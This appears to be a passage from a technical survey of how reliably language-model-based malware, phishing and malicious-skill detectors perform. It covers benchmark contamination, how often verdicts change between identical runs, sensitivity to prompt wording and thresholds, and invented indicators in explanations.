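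A large drop would have been harder to interpret, since strings are also real evidence. Someone who has never seen a sample can still recognise it as ransomware from its ransom note. The same problem affects the obfuscated packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. The paper renamed variables, encoded strings and rearranged the program's logic in both malicious and benign packages, so obfuscation alone doesn't reveal the label. But these changes make the code harder to read as well as harder to recognise, so a lower score wouldn't show which effect was responsible.

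Researchers can also test a model's memory directly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) did this for a related task, deciding whether warnings about vulnerable code are real. The researchers gave three models only the identifier of each case in a public benchmark and asked whether the case was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%, all close to chance. The models had apparently not learned to connect those identifiers with their labels, though they might still recognise the code itself.

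The same team searched 15,636 agent transcripts for remarks such as "I've seen this before" and found none. This is weak evidence against memorization, since a model can use a memorized answer without mentioning it.

A more common probe shows the model the start of a test item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *PromptArmor* (2025) used this method with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Only 3.5% of the completions were similar enough to the original to count as memorized.

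*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested how reliable such probes are, using mathematics problems and seven open-weight models. On problems from a contest held after all seven models were released, the models reproduced the last 20% of the text exactly in 6.2% of attempts when given the first 80%. These endings were predictable, often a short request such as "Find m+n". When given only 40% or 60% of a problem, the models produced no exact matches. Program code also contains a lot of predictable text, such as licence notices and standard imports, so it could cause similar false alarms.

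The probe can also miss contamination. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in a public mathematics benchmark word for word. Anand tested a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it, which completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may have kept some benefit from the contamination after losing the ability to recite the problems. Anand doesn't prove this, but recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence.

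For malware, reciting a file is also the wrong thing to test, because a model that cannot reproduce a single line of a decompiled program could still have learned from a vendor report that a certain control server belongs to a password stealer. Asking for the label given only a hash, domain or package name would be a more relevant test.

Screening for memorized samples doesn't necessarily fix the score, either. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, studied pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included certain test questions. Standard memorization detectors were close to chance for questions that appeared once (AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56) but nearly perfect for questions repeated 64 times or more. A memorization detector may therefore find a sample that hundreds of websites discuss but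 miss one described in a single report.

Wei and colleagues also found that removing memorized questions recovers the true score only if those questions are about as hard as the rest. If vendors write most about malware that is unusually hard to detect, for example, removing the memorized samples would leave the easier ones, and the corrected accuracy would still be too high. They propose that developers deliberately insert some test items into the training data to measure the effect of memorization on known cases, but only the company training the model can do this.

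### The drop on SOREL-20M

The trained readouts of Basciano and colleagues detected much less malware in SOREL-20M than in BODMAS. Their other results don't support memorization of BODMAS as the explanation.

| Method | Malware caught, BODMAS | Malware caught, SOREL-20M | AUROC, BODMAS | AUROC, SOREL-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, classifier on the embedding | 90.9% | 51.9% | 0.994 | 0.947 |
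| CLM-8B, embedding and 32 answers | 93.5% | 54.8% | 0.995 | 0.945 |
| Extracted facts, no language model | 88.2% | 66.5% | 0.990 | 0.950 |

The SOREL-20M samples date from early 2017 and are older than the BODMAS samples. Both collections were public long before the releases of Qwen3-8B in April 2025 and CLM-8B, which is built on it, in September 2026. Contamination could have inflated accuracy on either collection, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so only on BODMAS.

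The method without a language model also lost about 22 points. It cannot have memorized vendor reports, so its loss, at least, must come from differences between the two collections. The classifiers were trained on BODMAS malware, and the researchers also set the alarm thresholds using BODMAS files.

The methods that used CLM-8B lost more recall, about 39 points each, and some of the extra loss could in theory reflect memorization. But their AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks malicious files above benign ones, fell by 0.047 to 0.049, close to the simpler method's drop of 0.040. Much of the difference in recall therefore seems to come from where the malware scores lay relative to a fixed threshold. Basciano and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each new source of files. They did not test malware from after the models' release, which would have been a better check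 for contamination.

### Phishing, network and package datasets

Direct evidence is scarcest outside malware files. There appears to be no published test of whether language models have memorized the public phishing or network intrusion datasets. For example, memorization could have affected the scores in the e-mail comparison *JEV vs. LLMs* by an unknown amount.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) obtained 3.8 million reported messages from June 2025 to June 2026 through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, and kept 2.9 million as valid phishing e-mails. These e-mails could test models with earlier training cutoffs, but a fair test would also need legitimate e-mails from the same months, which are harder to obtain because they are private.

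The recent and obfuscated sets of Python packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* are useful, but neither fully separates the effect of memorization on measured accuracy from other causes.

Results from related security tasks are mildly reassuring. The agent in *Sifting the Noise* reached an F1 of 95.5% on code from five projects whose vulnerabilities and fixes dated from 10 to 12 months after the model's training cutoff. In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark in which models try to break into test systems, models did not do consistently better on vulnerabilities disclosed before their cutoff than on later or undisclosed ones. These results may not carry over to malware detection, because a malware verdict is a single label that a model could learn from one sentence in a vendor report, whereas finding and exploiting a vulnerability takes several steps.

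## Why the same artifact gets different verdicts on repeated runs

Most of the error rates above come from running a detector once on each file. Yang and colleagues also ran four skill scanners three times on the same skills, with the same settings and model (Qwen3.6). On MalWild, the set of 129 real skills from public hubs, AI-Infra-Guard gave verdicts that differed between runs for 83 skills (64.3%).

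### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious cause of differing verdicts is sampling. A temperature between 0 and 1 raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.1, the setting Choi used, the exponent is 10. If a model gives "malicious" a probability of 0.6 and "benign" 0.4, it will then write "malicious" 98.3% of the time. But if the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, it will write "malicious" only 69% of the time, so a low temperature doesn't make verdicts consistent when the probabilities are close. Models that write out their reasoning before the label have more chances to diverge, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument.

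The size of the effect depends on the model. When Basciano and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, 1.88% of Qwen3-8B's decisions changed, compared with 15.16% of Foundation-Sec-8B's, though the two models are about the same size. Presumably Foundation-Sec-8B gave both verdicts nearly equal probability on more of the files.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but verdicts can still vary. Cisco's documentation for skill-scanner, which Yang and colleagues cite, reports that verdicts changed for 14% of skills over five runs at temperature 0. Rounding partly explains this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

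Rounding makes results vary only when the chip changes the operations it performs or their order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), gave identical results down to the last bit. On a hosted model, the order changes because the server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The verdict on a file can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The programmer Simon Willison, who found the argument convincing, quotes its conclusion that varying load is "the primary reason" nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic. Providers could make the calculation independent of batch size, but it would run more slowly. In a test described in the same article,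 the job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Models running on a dedicated machine should vary less, and an experiment by Goldenits and colleagues is consistent with this. They ran 15 small models on rented GPUs at temperature 0, giving each model the same 40 web pages, cut to two lengths, five times. In 59 of the 1,200 combinations of model, page and length, some runs produced an answer in the required format and others didn't. In 58 of those, exactly one run differed from the other four, and the researchers noticed that it was often the first. They attributed this to the model loading and warming up, and discarded the first run in their main test. Discarding it makes the test more repeatable, but a detector in daily use will still have a first run after every restart.

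These counts concern the format of the answer. The phishing verdicts themselves seem to have been fully stable for some models. For all three Gemma 3 models, the number of times each score from 0 to 10 occurs is a multiple of five, as it would be if every page got the same score in all five runs.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Choi's model names were "floating tags", which point to whatever version the provider currently serves. Ollama Cloud, which hosted five of the six models, doesn't tell customers what hardware it uses or how precisely it stores model weights. The provider withdrew two other models, so Choi had to leave them out of the main comparison.

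It is hard to tell how much provider updates affect verdicts. Choi later resubmitted the malicious programs and compared 1,759 pairs of direct verdicts. The exact label matched in 91.8% of the pairs, and the decision to raise an alert matched in 98.0%. GLM-5.2 had the lowest label agreement, at 84.0%. But in a separate test of ten repeated runs, GLM-5.2 changed its label at least once for 14 of 29 malicious programs. If its labels for those 14 typically split eight to two, any two runs would disagree on about 17% of the 29 programs. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain all of GLM-5.2's 16% disagreement, without any provider update.

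Agents' verdicts also vary because agents choose what to read. AI-Infra-Guard works in three stages of up to 80 steps each, and in the first stages the model decides which files to open and what to search for. If it opens a different file in one run, every later step works from different evidence. Its scoring can then turn a small difference into a different verdict. A skill starts with 100 points and loses some for each finding. Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block, so a single finding blocks a skill if it is rated high severity but not if it is rated medium.

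Skillspector has a similar weak point, although it isn't an agent. It discards any finding the model confirms with confidence below 0.6, so a small drop in confidence between runs can remove the only reason for blocking a skill.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of artifacts whose verdict changes when someone repeats the run with the same input, so it excludes changes caused by rewording the prompt. It rises with the number of runs. Suppose that each run independently labels a file "malicious" with probability 0.9 and "benign" otherwise. The chance of at least one disagreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% over two runs, 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% over three, and 65% over ten.

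A study that runs a detector ten times on each file will therefore report a much higher flip rate than one that runs the same detector twice. If the only verdicts are "block" and "pass", the two-run flip rate is on average two thirds of the three-run rate, because two of the three possible pairs disagree whenever three runs are not unanimous. AI-Infra-Guard's three-run flip rate of 64.3% on MalWild means that two of its runs disagreed on about 43% of the skills on average, compared with 50% if each verdict were a coin toss.

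### Stable scores, unstable verdicts

An overall score can hide this completely. Here is an invented example with four malicious skills:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | caught | caught | missed |
| Skill B | caught | missed | caught |
| Skill C | missed | caught | caught |
| Skill D | caught | caught | caught |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Recall was the same in every run even though the verdict changed for three of the four skills, because each newly missed skill was offset by a newly detected one.

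Yang and colleagues found something close to this. In 23 of 28 combinations of scanner and dataset, the standard deviation of F1 over the three runs was at most about 0.02. The next table shows the results for their two datasets of real skills, MalWild and MSB-Wild. The number after each F1 score is its standard deviation, and "changed" is the three-run flip rate.

| Scanner (Qwen3.6) | MalWild F1 | MalWild changed | MSB-Wild F1 | MSB-Wild changed |
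|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 16.3% | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 2.4% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 33.3% | 0.967 ± 0.004 | 10.2% |
| skillspector | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 57.4% | 0.617 ± 0.016 | 42.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 64.3% | 0.891 ± 0.011 | 31.9% |

The two highest flip rates, both on MalWild, came with some change in F1, especially for AI-Infra-Guard. But on MSB-Wild, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 varied by only about one percentage point while almost a third of its verdicts changed.

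AI-Infra-Guard seems to have missed malicious MalWild skills in the main test mostly by chance, rather than because those skills were harder to detect. If every malicious skill had the same 72.6% probability of detection in each run, about 60% of them would get mixed verdicts over three runs, which is close to the 64.3% that Yang and colleagues observed for the whole dataset.

Flip rates were generally lower on the five datasets of skills that researchers built for testing, ranging from 1.2% to 6.3% for skill-scanner and from 11.2% to 24.4% for AI-Infra-Guard. Real skills, such as the 34 in MalWild that Yang and colleagues relabelled as benign, are often harder to classify. For such skills, the probability of a "malicious" verdict is more likely to be near 50%, where verdicts flip most.

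Skill-scanner was the steadiest of the four. It sends the model a single prompt, so runs have fewer places to diverge. It also applies rules that give the same result every time, but these can't explain its stability on MalWild, where the rules alone caught only 3.2% of the malicious skills. Yang and colleagues didn't test why it was steadier. The number of model calls is a plausible cause, but skill-vetter, an agent, makes many calls and was still much steadier than skillspector.

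A related task shows the same pattern with stronger models. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, using five prompts and running each of the 20 plugin-prompt combinations three times. In each of the three runs, Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in 35% of the combinations, but only 10 of the 20 combinations had the same result all three times. Five of those ten involved a plugin whose vulnerability no model ever found.

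Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three runs for 19 of the 20 combinations, GPT-5.4 for 17 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. Higher consistency didn't mean higher accuracy. Claude found the vulnerability in 63% of its runs and Gemini in 48%, and Gemini was consistent partly because it repeatedly missed the same vulnerabilities.

### Ten runs on the same programs

Choi's ten-run test covered three models and used 30 Windows and 29 Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The table counts the programs that a model flagged in some runs but not in others. It compares direct verdicts with verdicts that a fixed formula computed from the suspicious behaviours the model listed.

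| Model | Windows, direct | Windows, formula | Linux, direct | Linux, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 4 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 |

Verdicts were less stable when a fixed formula produced them, with 40 changed alert decisions in total against 20 for direct verdicts. The formula always gives the same score for the same list of behaviours, but the model listed different behaviours, or graded them differently, from run to run, and this changed the verdict. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the unstable programs also tended to have scores near the alert threshold on Windows, but not on Linux.

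Labels changed more often than alert decisions, particularly for malware. With direct verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label in all ten runs to 14 of the 15 benign Windows programs but only 5 of the 15 malicious ones. Many of these changes were between "suspicious" and "malicious", which doesn't matter if both labels send the file to an analyst but would on ClawHub, where only a "malicious" rating blocks downloads.

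Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception on Windows. Its direct label was stable for 13 of the 15 malicious programs but only 6 of the 15 benign ones, so someone who rescanned a benign program could easily see a warning appear or disappear.

Comparisons between detectors also vary from run to run. Direct verdicts were more accurate than the formula in all 30 pairs of runs, so that conclusion seems reliable for these programs. But the size of the advantage varied. Over ten runs, the largest advantage exceeded the smallest by 8.4 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the model. A single run on 59 programs could therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order if their true accuracies differed by only a few points.

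### What a majority vote can fix

One remedy is to run the detector several times and take the most common verdict. If each run independently returns "malicious" with probability 0.9, the majority verdict of three runs is "malicious" with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%. The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance that one run says "malicious" | Two runs disagree | Three runs not unanimous | Majority of three says "malicious" | Majority of five says "malicious" |
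|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 48% | 72% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 30% | 42% | 63% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

Voting makes the more likely label even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the file is malware, voting helps in the first row but barely helps in the second, where two separate three-run votes would still disagree 46% of the time. In the third row, voting lowers the chance of catching the file from 30% with a single run to 16.3% with a majority of five.

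Majority voting would be a serious problem for a scanner with low recall, such as AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 on MalWild. If each malicious skill had the same 9.5% chance of detection in every run, a majority vote over three runs would catch about 2.5% of them. Agents that vote on a security alert face the same problem when most of them are likely to be wrong.

Operators could instead flag a file if any run flags it. Under the same assumption, three runs would catch 25.9% of the malicious skills. But false alarms add up in the same way. A benign file with a 10% chance of being flagged in each run would have a 27.1% chance of being flagged at least once in three runs. Neef and colleagues recommend repeated runs for finding vulnerabilities, where an expert can check whether a reported flaw exists. Flagging a file because of a single run is harder to justify for a malware scanner that blocks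 files automatically.

These figures all assume independent runs. At temperature 0 the runs may be nearly identical, in which case extra runs add cost but little information. Repeated runs can be expensive for agents. Yang and colleagues estimate that one AI-Infra-Guard scan with GPT-5.4 costs $0.55, so three would cost about $1.66 per skill.

### Scores without a random draw

Reading a model's answer probabilities directly avoids sampling, and CLM-8B gave identical answers when Basciano and colleagues resubmitted files in new sessions. Small numerical differences can still change an answer. In another of their tests, repeating the verdict question on 916 files changed about five answers (0.55%). When they began reusing stored calculations between questions and also switched GPUs, the probabilities moved by 0.003 on average, and 0.35% of the answers crossed the 50% mark.

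For a trained readout, more of the variation comes from training. Basciano and colleagues trained the classifier on CLM-8B's embedding five times with different random seeds. The AUROC hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, but pairs of the resulting classifiers disagreed on an average of 1.26% of the test files.

In a second round of training with different settings, two of the five versions stopped training too early and caught only 50.1% and 60.8% of the malware, while the other three caught about 89% to 91%. Average disagreement rose to 10.55%. The two failed versions had visibly lower scores on the validation files, so a developer who checked would have noticed them before release. A simpler classifier on the same embedding, a logistic regression, changed only 0.01% of its decisions between seeds.

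Basciano and colleagues found that compressing CLM-8B changed 16.88% of its decisions, while switching devices changed 8.69%. To fit the model on a laptop, they stored its weights with about 5 bits each instead of 16. The laptop version still ranked files well, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.992 for the original on a workstation. But its scores had shifted towards "benign" while the alarm threshold stayed the same, so recall fell from 90.3% to 52.2% and the false positive rate from 1.9% to 0.2%.

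A hosted provider could compress a model in the same way without changing its name, and customers of a service like Ollama Cloud would have no direct way to tell. Basciano and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each deployment, but an operator can't do this without knowing that the model has changed. The operator could check for changes by rescanning a fixed set of labelled files at regular intervals.

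## How the wording of a prompt changes the verdict

The runs compared above used the same prompt each time. Operators also edit their prompts, and for some detectors a small edit changes far more verdicts than a rerun does.

Some edits to a prompt should not change the verdict. "Is this program malware?" and "Does this file contain malicious software?" mean the same thing, so a detector that flags a file under one wording and clears it under the other is inconsistent. The verdict should also stay the same if the user asks whether the program is benign, lists the possible answers in another order, or adds harmless filler to the file's description.

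Other edits change the task. An operator might tell the model to count insecure code as malicious, err on the side of caution, or answer "suspicious" when in doubt. If the verdicts then change, they may be worse, but the change isn't a sign of inconsistency, because the operator asked for it.

### Questions that mean the same thing

Basciano and colleagues used 916 Windows programs to test edits that should make no difference, with ten paraphrases of every question. The table shows how many of CLM-8B's decisions changed. Its direct verdict counted as "malware" if the probability was at least 50%.

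| Change | Direct verdict | 32 questions | Classifier on the embedding | Embedding and 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated request) | 0.55% | – | – | – |
| Question inverted | 1.31% | – | – | – |
| Two options swapped | 0.00% | – | – | – |
| 10% harmless padding | 1.40% | 18.03% | 11.52% | 8.59% |
| Paraphrase (average) | 26.14% | 23.40% | 23.22% | 18.81% |

Paraphrasing the request changed about one in four direct verdicts, nearly 50 times as many as repeating it word for word did. Inverting the question had almost no effect, so a detector can pass one of these tests and fail another.

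CLM-8B gets a perfect score for swapped options because it compares the file's description with each possible answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Among the ten models whose input limits could fit the descriptions, swapping the options changed up to 35.97% of verdicts (for Liquid d1-3B), and inverting the question changed between 1.31% and 61.88%.

The 61.88% rate belongs to Liquid d1-omni-600M, a very small model. A rate that high suggests the model often gives the same answer however the question is worded. If it outputs "yes" to both "Is this malware?" and "Is this benign?", its verdict flips every time. Its direct verdicts were also no better than chance at ranking files, with an AUROC of 0.40.

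Wording can also change a model's answers outside security. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for permitted answers. According to Basciano and colleagues, Rafe and Das found that exchanging "yes" and "no" flipped 50.5% of Jev's answers. Rafe and Das also cite work by Sun and colleagues showing that such a model can follow an option's name instead of its definition. Basciano and colleagues couldn't check whether Jev does the same with malware because its terms of use prohibit malware analysis.

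Larger models than these may cope better with paraphrases, but the tests didn't include any.

### Why a threshold fits only one wording

Rewording the prompt changed almost as many decisions from the trained readouts as from the direct verdict. This is partly because the alarm threshold, which is set to flag at most 1% of a group of benign files, depends on the scores those files received under one particular wording.

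Suppose a detector flags files that score above 0.80. Three malicious files score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.84, and the highest-scoring benign file scores 0.79, so the detector gets all four right. If a paraphrase of the prompt lowers every score by 0.10, the malicious files still rank above the benign one and the AUROC doesn't change, but the detector misses two of the three because they are now below the threshold. If another paraphrase raises every original score by 0.05, the benign file becomes a false alarm.

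Small movements in a model's embedding are enough to change the verdicts of a classifier that uses it. When harmless import lines and strings made up 25% of the descriptions in the padding test, none of CLM-8B's direct verdicts changed, but the recall of the classifier on its embedding fell from 88.3% to 50.5% on 111 malicious files.

Paraphrasing causes a further problem for a readout built on several questions, because the readout has also learned how much weight to give each answer. If a paraphrase makes the model more likely to say that a program injects code into other processes, the readout will still treat that answer as strong evidence.

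Rewording doesn't seem to destroy the useful information, though. Basciano and colleagues also asked the 32 questions in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK and in that of capa, a tool that identifies what a program can do. This time they fitted a new readout to each set of answers. In 37 of 39 comparisons, the technical vocabularies ranked files as well as plain English did. So a detector can probably work with many wordings, as long as its operator refits the readout and the threshold for the one in use.

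### Phishing verdicts under ten system prompts

An e-mail agent usually receives two sets of instructions. The system prompt sets the agent's role and priorities, stays in place across messages, and is normally hidden from the user. The user prompt comes with each message and contains the request for a decision.

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested ten system prompts on each of eleven models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. With each prompt, every model judged 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate e-mails at temperature 0. All the e-mails were synthetic, but the phishing ones contained real malicious links.

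GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing e-mails under a prompt that put security first and 97% under one that put efficiency first. However, the security prompt also made it block about 83% of legitimate e-mails, so neither prompt would be usable.

Six of the ten prompts set a general attitude. The table gives their averages over all eleven models.

| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
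|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| None (minimal instructions) | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Much of this variation follows from the instructions in the prompts. An operator who prefers speed to caution should expect the agent to block less. But some of the prompts also made the average model worse at telling phishing from legitimate mail. With the efficiency prompt, it let through more phishing and blocked more legitimate mail than with the minimal one. The helpfulness and trust prompts both increased the same two errors compared with the balanced one. A change in caution alone would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

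Litvak also varied the system and user prompts separately on the two Gemini models. With both prompts neutral, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of the phishing e-mails. A security-focused system prompt raised this to 98.5%, and a security-focused user prompt raised it to 67.4%. With both, the model caught 85.7%, fewer than with the system prompt alone. Litvak puts the effect of the user prompt at only 0.9 percentage points, but that is the average of a 14.6-point gain with the neutral system prompt and a 12.8-point loss with the security-focused one.

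The remaining four prompts gave specific advice. With one that told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate mail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a much better detector with the best of the specific prompts, catching 90.9% of the phishing and blocking 7.1% of the legitimate mail, than with the six general prompts, under which it caught an average of 94.6% but blocked 81.2% of the legitimate mail. Litvak warns that narrow instructions like the domain check can harm stronger models, citing a fall in Claude Haiku 4.5's recall from that 94.6% average to 75.4%. That comparison is misleading because it leaves out how much legitimate mail the model blocked under the general prompts.

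The domain check's more serious weakness is that it suited the benchmark. The sender and link domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate e-mails, whereas real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video meetings hosted elsewhere. On 100 extra legitimate e-mails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. With the check, GPT-4o-mini also caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing e-mails whose sender and link domains matched.

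Litvak's last prompt kept the domain check but let the model block a matching e-mail if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the 73 difficult e-mails, and its false positive rate rose only to 8.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 2.8% of legitimate mail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 51.9% and DeepSeek v3.2 blocked 79.9%. An organisation that tuned this prompt on one model and then switched to another could block most of its legitimate mail.

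### Changing what counts as malicious

Yang and colleagues openly changed the task when they revised the prompt for skill-vetter. They told the model not to excuse an attack just because the skill contains no code, that deceiving the user counts as an attack even if no file or password is at risk, and that delayed harm still counts. They also listed things that don't justify rejection by themselves, such as security flaws, missing permission declarations and files the model couldn't read.

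The table shows the average F1 over three runs, before and after the revision. SkillSafetyBench is the benchmark that was not used to write the new prompt.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 0.878 → 0.905 | 0.867 → 0.933 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| SkillTrustBench | 0.952 → 0.966 | 0.962 → 0.971 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| SkillSafetyBench | 0.445 → 0.402 | 0.496 → 0.723 | 0.772 → 0.877 |

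F1 rose in eight of the nine settings and fell for Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench. The new prompt didn't help there, though the fall may be chance, since it is about the size of the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.040 and 0.029). DeepSeek-V4 improved the most on the same benchmark, but its results became erratic. It missed an average of 65 of the 154 malicious skills, with a standard deviation of 22 between runs.

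On SkillTrustBench, as on MalSkillBench, GPT-5.4 gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms, which fell from 53 to 15 out of 150.

Some of the improvement comes from the new prompt matching the labels more closely, because it defines malice in nearly the same way as Yang and colleagues did when they rechecked the real skills. That definition is sensible for a hub that blocks malware, but some of the old verdicts might be more useful for a hub that is also meant to warn users about insecure skills.

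### Five ways of asking about a package

Prompting methods are harder to classify. They leave the question alone but change what surrounds it, for example by adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Ryan and colleagues compared five of them on their sample of 10 malicious and 93 benign Python files:

- Zero-shot prompting asks the question with no examples.
- Few-shot prompting includes some examples with answers.
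- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason in steps before it answers.
- Tree-of-thoughts prompting has it explore several lines of reasoning and abandon weak ones.
- Self-consistency generates several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

The table gives F1 at temperature 0 for five of the 13 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | Self-consistency |
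|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Granite 4.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Devstral Small | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

With few-shot prompting, 11 of the 13 models had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.22 at every temperature. A detector that flagged all 103 files would score 0.18, so the examples made these models about as useful as flagging everything. The paper doesn't compare different sets of examples, and this particular set may be the problem.

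No prompting method was best for every model. Gemma 4 31B made no errors with a plain question and was nearly useless with tree-of-thoughts prompting, while Phi-4 showed nearly the opposite pattern. F1 averaged over all models and temperatures ranged from 0.23 to 0.74 between methods, while F1 ranged only from 0.53 to 0.58 between temperatures.

The prompting methods hardly differed when the task was to name the suspicious behaviours in 370 malicious packages, with average F1 ranging from 0.43 to 0.49. One explanation is that the prompting method mainly changes how readily a model labels a package malicious, and has less effect on what it detects in the code.

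### Keeping verdicts stable when prompts change

The best-supported remedy is to treat the prompt, readout and threshold as one unit, refitting the last two whenever the prompt changes. Basciano and colleagues did this for every detector they tested, and with the wording fixed, false positive rates on new files stayed below 2%. Freezing the prompt makes verdicts more predictable but doesn't improve a poor prompt. Published scores should also include the prompt, and Ryan and colleagues recommend recording the prompting method and temperature with every result.

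Before changing a prompt, an operator can run the old and new versions, along with a few paraphrases of each, on the same labelled artifacts. This is a regression test, a standard software check that an update hasn't broken something. This kind of test would have exposed CLM-8B's sensitivity to paraphrase and the false alarms that Litvak's last prompt caused with DeepSeek v3.2. There is no direct evidence yet on how much such testing reduces errors in daily use.

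A test of a reworded prompt should compare its flip rate with the rate for an unchanged prompt, because a scanner like AI-Infra-Guard changes many of its verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. The test should count recall and false positives separately. It should also include the harmless cases that the detector is most likely to misclassify under the new instruction, such as legitimate e-mails with links to other domains. Litvak advises choosing the prompt separately for each model, using e-mails that were not used to write it.

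Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and average the scores. This should help if some wordings raise a file's score and others lower it, but not if they all shift it in the same direction. It would take fairly little extra compute with a model like CLM-8B, which can process a file's description once and reuse the result for every question. The averaged score would need its own threshold.

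None of these studies measured the effect of averaging over paraphrases, so the evidence is indirect. *Distilling LLM Ensemble Annotations for Weakly Supervised Malware Classification Using QLoRA* (2026) combined different models' answers to the same prompt, which asked for the family of each of 200 malware samples. GPT-4.1, the most accurate single model, was right on 142, and a majority vote of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen was right on 148. Ryan and colleagues found no average gain from self-consistency, which takes a vote over several answers to the same prompt. Its mean F1 was 0.58, the same as for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

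## Invented indicators, technique labels and justifications

A detector can give the right verdict with an explanation that misleads the analyst. Suppose a model flags a program as malicious and explains that the program sends stolen files to a certain internet address. If that address doesn't occur anywhere in the program, the model has invented it. If the address is there but belongs to an ordinary update server, the model has mislabelled it. If the model would have given the same verdict without the address, the explanation may be true, but it isn't why the model flagged the program.

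These faults need different tests. Researchers can find invented items by searching the artifact for each item the model names, or by asking the model about items they know are absent. They need reference labels from experts to find mislabelled items. To find out whether a reason affected the verdict, they have to remove or change it and see whether the verdict changes.

### Questions about absent items

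Basciano and colleagues adapted a test that others had developed for models that describe images. They gave ten models text descriptions of Windows programs and asked whether each description contained a particular imported function, string or capability (a behaviour that the tool capa identified). A "yes" for an absent item was a fabrication. Some absent items were random, some were common in other programs, and some usually occur with items that were present.

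| Absent item | Fabrication rate, ten models | CLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% to 16.5% | 10.6% |
| Common in other programs | 0.1% to 19.1% | 1.3% |
| Usually found with items that are present | 0% to 19.8% | 1.1% |

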